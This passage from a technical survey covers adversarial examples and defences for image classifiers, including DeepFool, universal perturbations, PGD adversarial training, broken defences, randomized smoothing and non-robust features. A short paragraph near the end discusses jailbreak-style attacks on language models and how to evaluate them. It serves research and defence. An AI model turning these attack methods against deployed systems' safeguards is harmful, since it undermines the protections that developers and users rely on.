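In the earlier example, the 150,528 weights of size 0.01 form a vector of length 3.88, so an image with a score of 10.5 lies 10.5 / 3.88 = 2.7 from the boundary. The gradient sign change with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ also has this length, because it coincides with the shortest L2 change when all the weights have the same size. When the weights are unequal, the shortest L2 change alters inputs with larger weights more.

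For a network, DeepFool replaces $f$ with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats from there until the label changes:

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$$

This is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The points can approach the boundary without crossing it, so the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% at the end. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class $k$ as

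$$\frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_c(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_c(x_i)\|_2}$$

where $c$ is the original label, and steps towards the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

They summarised a network's robustness as the average of $\|r\|_2 / \|x\|_2$ over the test images, the length of the change divided by the length of the image. The table gives the estimates from DeepFool and the two older attacks. For the fast gradient sign method, they used the same $\varepsilon$ for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them.

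| Network (data) | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | 2013 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

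For the two ImageNet networks, changes averaging about 1/370 and 1/530 of the image vector's length were enough to change the prediction. The accompanying text rounds these figures to a thousandth, which makes the networks look more fragile than the table does. Accuracy did not reliably predict robustness. Of the two networks tested on each dataset, the more accurate one needed the smaller change on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but the larger one on MNIST.

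The comparison makes the fast gradient sign method look weaker than it is, because that method is designed to limit the L-infinity norm, not the L2 norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured L-infinity norms instead, using a version of DeepFool adapted to them, the fast gradient sign method's changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, because it moves toward whichever boundary appears nearest at each step, so the distances it reports are upper bounds on the true ones.

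### One change for almost every image

DeepFool computes a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that would alter the label of most images when added to them. Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images. Whenever adding $v$ leaves an image's label unchanged, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change $\Delta v$ that pushes the altered image over a boundary. It adds this to $v$, then replaces the result with the nearest vector of the permitted size:

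$$v \leftarrow P_\xi(v + \Delta v)$$

Here $P_\xi$ stands for the replacement and $\xi$ for the size limit. The algorithm repeats the pass until the share of images with changed labels reaches a target.

They built universal perturbations from 10,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 256-level scale, and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The fooling rate in the table is the share of images whose predicted label changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The last column gives the lowest and highest fooling rates for the same perturbation on the other five networks.

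| Network used to build the perturbation | Fooling rate, same network | Fooling rates, other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

Transfer was strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but the rate was at least 39% for every pairing. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than the number of ImageNet classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. Most of the changed labels fell into a few classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the input space.

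A universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while a random vector of the same length fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that if the decision boundaries near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random change that fools the network, with a norm of around 20,000.

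To see what the boundaries have in common, they computed the shortest change that takes each of many images to a boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it. They scaled each change to length 1 and placed them side by side in a matrix. The matrix's singular values fell faster than they would for unrelated directions, so most of the directions lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random vector of norm 2,000 in the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images.

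In a linear classifier with two classes, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is the same everywhere, so one vector can push every image on the same side across it. The networks fall between that case and one in which each image has its own unrelated direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed that adversarial changes carry over from one image to another because the direction of the change matters more than the starting image. This is partly right, but a change computed for one random image fooled CaffeNet on far fewer of the other images than a universal perturbation of the same length did.

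### Printed images and text

All of these attacks fed exact pixel values to the network. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the altered images would still fool a network when seen through a camera. They printed ordinary and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, using 102 random images for each attack and each $\varepsilon$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 16, the network correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered images but 36.4% of those altered by a single gradient sign step. The iterative attack that targets the least likely class had reduced accuracy to 1.0% before printing, but accuracy rose to 60.0% on the photographs, compared with 71.1% on photographs of the unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attack relies on finely matched pixel values, which printing and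 photography destroy.

They had made no effort to help the changes survive, and took the photographs indoors from roughly straight ahead. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that nobody had tested these prints at more extreme angles and distances. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a claim that adversarial examples are harmless to a moving car because its view keeps changing, and later attacks on road signs that worked from a passing car. Attackers can do better by accounting for the printer and camera when they compute the changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment this way, with changes of at most 16 levels, and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero.

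Text needs a different definition of a small change, because a word can't be changed by a tiny fraction the way a pixel value can be changed by 1/255. Researchers count edits, such as swapped letters or replaced words, and require that a reader would still give the same answer. Spam senders had worked within similar limits since 2004. For neural networks, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, used the gradient to choose replacement words in film reviews and flipped the network's judgement of whether a review was positive. The new words often made the sentences ungrammatical. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, added a distracting sentence to a passage without changing the correct answer to a question about it, and many models then answered wrongly.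 An added sentence is easy to see, so "small" here refers to the effect on the meaning. Limiting the number of edits is a much weaker guarantee that the meaning is preserved than limiting changes to pixel values, because adding one "not" can reverse a sentence.

### Theorems on random inputs and random networks

The experiments leave open whether errors so close to the input are accidents of particular networks or unavoidable in high dimensions. One group of theorems derives such errors from geometry alone. On a sphere of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies within a few multiples of $R/\sqrt{d}$ of the equator. In 150,528 dimensions, about 99.7% of the surface lies within $0.008R$ of it. If a classifier splits the sphere at the equator, almost every point is therefore very close to the other class. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks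 via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) summarises results by Fawzi, Mahloujifar and others that extend this to any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable classes.

These theorems do not require the classifier to be linear, so linearity cannot be the only possible cause. But they assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole shape, and photographs are a tiny and unusual part of the space of pixel values. People can label photographs so that no imperceptible change alters the label, which would be impossible if the classes of photographs were as close together as the two halves of the sphere. Other researchers extended the results to images produced by certain generative models, but the extended results still assume a particular distribution.

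Another group of theorems concerns a fixed input and a network with random weights, drawn as they are before training. The linear case shows what to expect. If the $d$ weights are independent with variance $1/d$, then $\|w\|_2$ is close to 1 and $w \cdot x$ is typically about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. By DeepFool's formula, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is also about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that nearly the same distance holds for random fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) replaced the narrowing condition with a much milder one. Their proof shows that such a network is very close to linear in a fairly large ball around the input, and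 that a single gradient step is enough to change the sign of the output. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed this near-linearity, but the proof covers only untrained networks.

Convolutional networks were harder to analyse because they apply the same weights at every position of the image, so their large weight matrices contain far less randomness. Daniely proved in 2025 that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but did not give a way to find them. For an arbitrary input $x$, the proof guarantees an adversarial example within a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ counts only the channels at each position, such as the three colours of a pixel. With so few channels, the change could be nearly as large as the image.

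### The 2026 proof for convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of input values. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, since it matches the random linear classifier. They consider networks that decide between two classes by the sign of one output $H(x)$, and assume that:

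- the depth is a constant, and the number of channels does not grow too much from one layer to the next;
- every layer has enough channels compared with the logarithm of the number of positions;
- all weights are independent Gaussian numbers on the usual scale for the start of training;
- the activation function is smooth, which excludes the ReLU but allows rounded versions of it.

For a fixed input whose values all lie between -1 and 1, one gradient step of constant length then changes the sign of the output with a probability of at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, the input's length $\|x\|_2$ is about $\sqrt{N}$, so the step is only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ as long as the input.

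The proof rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most some constant $a$ in size. The gradient at $x$ has a length of at least some constant $C$. And within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

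This is more than $a$, so the sign must flip. Daniely and Mehalel use a slightly more technical argument to show that a single straight step also works. The third fact is a precise version of the linear explanation, because it limits how much the function can curve before the attack succeeds.

For ImageNet networks with 150,528 input values, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.0026, and DeepFool's scores for the two trained networks were 0.0019 and 0.0027. On CIFAR-10 the formula gives 0.018, and the measured scores were 0.023 and 0.030. On MNIST it gives 0.036, but the measured scores were three to six times as large. The formula and the scores are similar on photographs, but this is weak evidence because the theorem does not specify a constant factor and does not apply to these networks.

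That constant could be very large. For a network with five convolutional layers, even with an activation whose slope is 1 everywhere, the published lower limit on the gradient's length is about 0.00001. An output of size 1 could then need a step of about 70,000, but an image with 150,528 values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. Real gradients are probably far longer than this limit. The theorem also requires many channels. For a grid of 224 by 224 positions, the published bound on the failure probability is small only if every layer has at least about 3,000 channels. By the theorem's definition, this includes the input layer, which has three channels for a colour photograph. The theorem therefore shows how the distance shrinks as networks and inputs grow, but gives no usable figure for a network of ordinary size.

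The larger omission is training, which makes the weights no longer independent or random. Vardi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a property of random networks may disappear when training begins. They studied two-layer ReLU networks and found natural settings in which gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads to a network that small input changes can fool, even when a robust network that classifies all the training data correctly exists. In those settings, the training method causes the errors, and high dimension alone does not force them.

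Melamed and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, traced the problem to parts of the weights that training never changes. If all the training data lie in a subspace, each update to the first layer also lies in that subspace. The parts of the weights that point out of it keep their random starting values, so a small step out of the subspace can change the predicted label. Starting with a variance of $1/d^2$ instead of the usual $1/d$ makes these parts so small that the step would have to be about as long as the input itself to change the label. A penalty on large weights during training also shrinks them. Both of these papers analyse only two-layer networks. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem covers deeper networks, but only before training.

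## Attempts to make predictions robust (from 2014)

The fast gradient sign method made it affordable to produce fresh adversarial examples throughout training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues used it for adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against its current weights. Their loss gives equal weight to each image and its altered copy:

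$$\tilde{J}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\; y\big)$$

A linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, shows what this asks of the weights. The attack lowers the correct class's lead by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss on the altered copy is exactly

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

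This is close to 0 only if the lead is well above $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is 10.5 in the earlier example with 150,528 weights. An ordinary penalty on large weights keeps shrinking them however large the lead is, whereas adversarial training has little effect on them once the lead is large enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25. The error rate of a maxout network on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error rate between 86% and 90%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, although part of this gain came from a larger network and longer training.

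The network's average confidence on the altered digits it misclassified was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate is for the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so it does not show how the network would perform against a stronger attack.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the guarantee they wanted instead of from a particular attack. They looked for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

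$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, no change within the budget can fool the network. Finding that maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

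1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss there, and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Move any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the permitted range.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, then update the weights using the loss at the final point.

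This is the iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues with a random start added. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each and an $\varepsilon$ of 8 levels on the 256-level scale, so a pixel value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection in step 3 reduces to 108. Training with PGD takes much more computation, because the seven attack steps need seven extra runs of backpropagation for every weight update.

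The approach depends on PGD finding a loss close to the true maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. The experiment cannot rule out an isolated peak that gradient methods miss.

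Danskin's theorem partly justifies the approach to the outer problem, because it implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst input is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, since ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

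Networks of the same design correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under a single gradient sign step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Accuracy fell as the attacks took more steps, so the accuracy measured under a given attack is an upper limit on the network's true robustness.

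Network size mattered more than in ordinary training. Small MNIST networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. Training against single steps with a large $\varepsilon$ also failed, because the network learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. This remains a problem for training methods that use less computation. In experiments on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 0% for one single-step method at the largest of four budgets. Training with ten PGD steps gave 4.13% at the same budget.

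### Defensive distillation

Other researchers looked for defences that did not need adversarial examples during training. The best known was defensive distillation, which Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others proposed. It trains two networks of the same design and divides the scores by a temperature $T$, such as 100, before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/T}}$$

The first network learns from the ordinary labels at temperature $T$. The second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, then makes its predictions with $T = 1$. In the original tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

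The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified an existing attack and fooled a distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explains why the older attacks had failed. During training, the second network's scores become about $T$ times larger, which offsets the division by $T$. The average total size of the ten scores was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Without the division, the softmax turns such large scores into probabilities of almost exactly 0 and 1. If the top score leads by 200, for example, the runner-up's probability is about $e^{-200}$, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The derivatives of the probabilities also round to 0, so an attack that follows them leaves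 the image unchanged.

The decision boundary had hardly moved. Dividing the scores by $T$ again was enough to make the 2013 search work. Carlini and Wagner also built new attacks that use the raw scores, minimising the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target class's score. These attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the scores were divided by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

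### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

Distillation had hidden the gradient by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same fault in seven of nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. The seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly.

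Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for networks' sensitivity to small input changes. The encoding is also flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its derivative is useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong, but an attack that followed them for many steps still worked.

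One random defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and padded it with zeros before classification. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the gradient for the next, so this defence needed a different attack, which averages the gradients over many choices to find a change that works for most of them. PixelDefend used a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones before classifying it. Differentiating through that long computation is impractical, but its output is close to its input, so the attack computes gradients as if this stage left the image unchanged.

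The table compares the accuracies in the original evaluations with those under the new attacks, all with a maximum change of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Data | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
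| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the published figure. Adding thermometer encoding made it less robust, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack.

Several checks could have exposed the other defences earlier. A single-step attack should never beat a many-step attack, and an attacker without access to the network should never beat one who has it. Accuracy should fall to zero when the allowed change is very large, since the attacker can then replace the image entirely. If random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is not working.

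Athalye and colleagues' main rule is that a defence must be tested against an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete by someone who knows how it works. Resisting older attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because they were not designed for this defence. Limiting the attacker's computing time does not show robustness either, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They also recommend counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack tried. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and a second succeeds on the other half, the network's accuracy is 50% under each attack, but it is robust on none of the images.

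### A guarantee from random noise

An adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker missed something, so its failure does not prove that a defence works. Certified defences prove that no change to the input within a given distance can alter the prediction. Szegedy and colleagues took an early step towards such proofs by computing Lipschitz bounds, but these were far too loose for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved on a method that works for classifiers of any size or design.

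Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing one, $f$. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If $f$ gives its most frequent answer with probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer with probability at most $p_B$, then no change with an L2 norm below $R$ can alter the answer of $g$:

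$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $p$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Then $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B$ is at most 0.1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is 1.28 and −1.28 at these values, so

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

If the share of "cat" answers rises to 99%, the radius rises to 1.16.

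The proof asks which classifier, out of all those that answer "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies, loses the most when the image moves by $\delta$. It turns out to be a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. After the move, its share of "cat" answers is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, moving the input by 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to about 61%, and moving it by 0.64 reduces the share to 50%, which loses the majority. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share after the same move. So the radius cannot be increased without knowing more about $f$.

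In practice, one has to estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most frequent label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. The procedure abstains if the limit is not above one half. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, it cannot certify a radius above roughly $4\sigma$.

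The classifier $f$ has to cope with heavy noise, so they trained it on noisy images. Goodfellow and colleagues had found noisy training useless against the gradient sign attack, but they tested a single run of the network instead of a vote over noisy copies, and used much larger changes. The ImageNet results were:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
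| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small for images of this size. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, moves each value by a third of one level on the 256-level scale. The changes in the 2013 ostrich examples had an average length of about 2.5, and certified accuracy at that length would be between 12% and 19%, based on the table. Certification took 110 seconds per image, while a plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

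### Non-robust features

None of these defences explains why ordinary training produces such fragile networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks are using real patterns in the data that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

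$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Non-robust features help predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make them misleading. Imagine 10,000 pixels that are each 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.1. One pixel provides almost no evidence. But the standard deviation of their average is only 0.001, so the average separates cats from dogs almost perfectly. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.02 turns a cat's average into a dog's, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it encourages a network to use this average.

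The idea complements the linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up. Ilyas and colleagues add that different networks should respond to the same changes because they have learned the same patterns from similar data.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such patterns:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
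2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

Nearly all of the new training labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be relabeled as a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call dogs cats and do badly on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the harder one.

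Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. They concluded that both the data and the training method contribute to the lack of robustness. An explanation of a network's answer therefore cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people if the network relies on patterns they cannot see.

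Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations might add a little of the target class's robust features to the relabelled images. He found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy when labels were random. The objection is weaker for the harder version of the experiment, where relying on the visible content would lead a network to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn the correct classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so their account covers only some adversarial examples.

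Others doubt that these patterns should be called "features". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are real properties of objects or artefacts of how the images were made and processed, and cites experiments in which people guessed the network's label for some kinds of adversarial image better than chance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examines the claim that they are features across several ways of training a network. The relabelling experiment shows that the patterns help to predict labels in the same dataset, but not whether they would help with photographs collected in a different way.

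### Features in superposition

Two papers from 2025 place the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the layer, but the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Reading off feature $j$, with direction $v_j$, therefore gives its own activation $a_j$ plus some interference from the others:

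$$v_j \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

On ordinary inputs, most activations are zero, so the interference is small and a threshold can remove it. But an attacker can activate many features at once, in combinations that natural images never produce. Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps by 0.04 with each of 250 other directions. Raising those 250 features by 0.1 each adds $250 \times 0.1 \times 0.04 = 1$ to the reading for "cat", as much as a fully active "cat" feature would, with no sign of a cat in the image. Tiny effects add up the same way in the linear explanation, but across pixels instead of features.

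The condition for superposition is common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an ImageNet network that computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer with 512 dimensions. Researchers had shown in 2022 that interference makes small artificial networks vulnerable. But having more features than dimensions does not prove that interference causes most errors in large networks. It also does not explain the relabelling experiment, because a new network can learn to recognise real cats from adversarial changes only if those changes resemble something in pictures of real cats.

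### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers now report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it to compare published networks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024, and 30 for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

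On CIFAR-10, *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of these networks, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, and described the best, from 2023, as the state of the art. That network classified 93.25% of unaltered images correctly and was trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a test question on Nicholas Carlini's website. A network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had already scored higher, withstanding AutoAttack on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images, or 73.7%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8%, which they measured with a single attack.

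Some recent methods score well below these figures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists results for another 2026 method, tested on a smaller network. That method's CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 60.44% under the weakest attack tried to 48.10% under the strongest. Large networks and very large amounts of synthetic data seem to account for much of the difference.

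A perfect score may be impossible with changes of this size. In the 2024 study, participants (probably three people) viewed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network, and were clearly worse at recognising them than the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have recognised all the other altered images, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%. Some changes of 8/255 evidently make a 32-by-32-pixel picture hard for people to recognise too, which breaks the assumption that the correct label stays the same. The human sample is very small, but the study's projections of accuracy from network size and data also levelled off near 90%.

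ImageNet scores are not directly comparable with these CIFAR-10 scores. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value is half the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but an ImageNet input has 150,528 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the allowed change can reach an L2 norm of 6.1 on ImageNet, compared with 1.7 on CIFAR-10. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255 and checks their robustness with AutoAttack and 100 steps of PGD, so the 2017 method remains a basis for current work.

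A fixed set of attacks makes defenses easy to compare but does not adapt to each one. RobustBench therefore marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. *Auto-ART* automates some of the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommended, such as comparing attacks with and without access to the network. It also tests several norms, because a network trained against one kind of change may be weak against another.

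In attacks on language models, the attacker rewrites or adds text to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. As with other attacks on text, no norm measures the size of the change, so robustness cannot be reported as a score at a fixed size, such as 8/255 for images. The gradient is also a poorer guide than it is for pixels, so a failed search is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images. An evaluation has to state which text the attacker controls, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as a success. Athalye and colleagues' rule that the attacker should know the defence still applies.

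## Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same (2017)

The attacks described so far were meant to change a network's answer. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the same methods to change the explanation while keeping the answer. They call an explanation fragile if an imperceptible change to the input can make it substantially different without changing the predicted class. In one of their examples, a network that checks pathology images for cancer may correctly label both an image and its altered copy as malignant, but the saliency map for the copy could lead a doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

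### The same search with a different objective

Write $I(x)$ for the explanation of the prediction at $x$, and $D$ for a measure of the difference between two explanations. The attack looks for

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{same predicted class}$$

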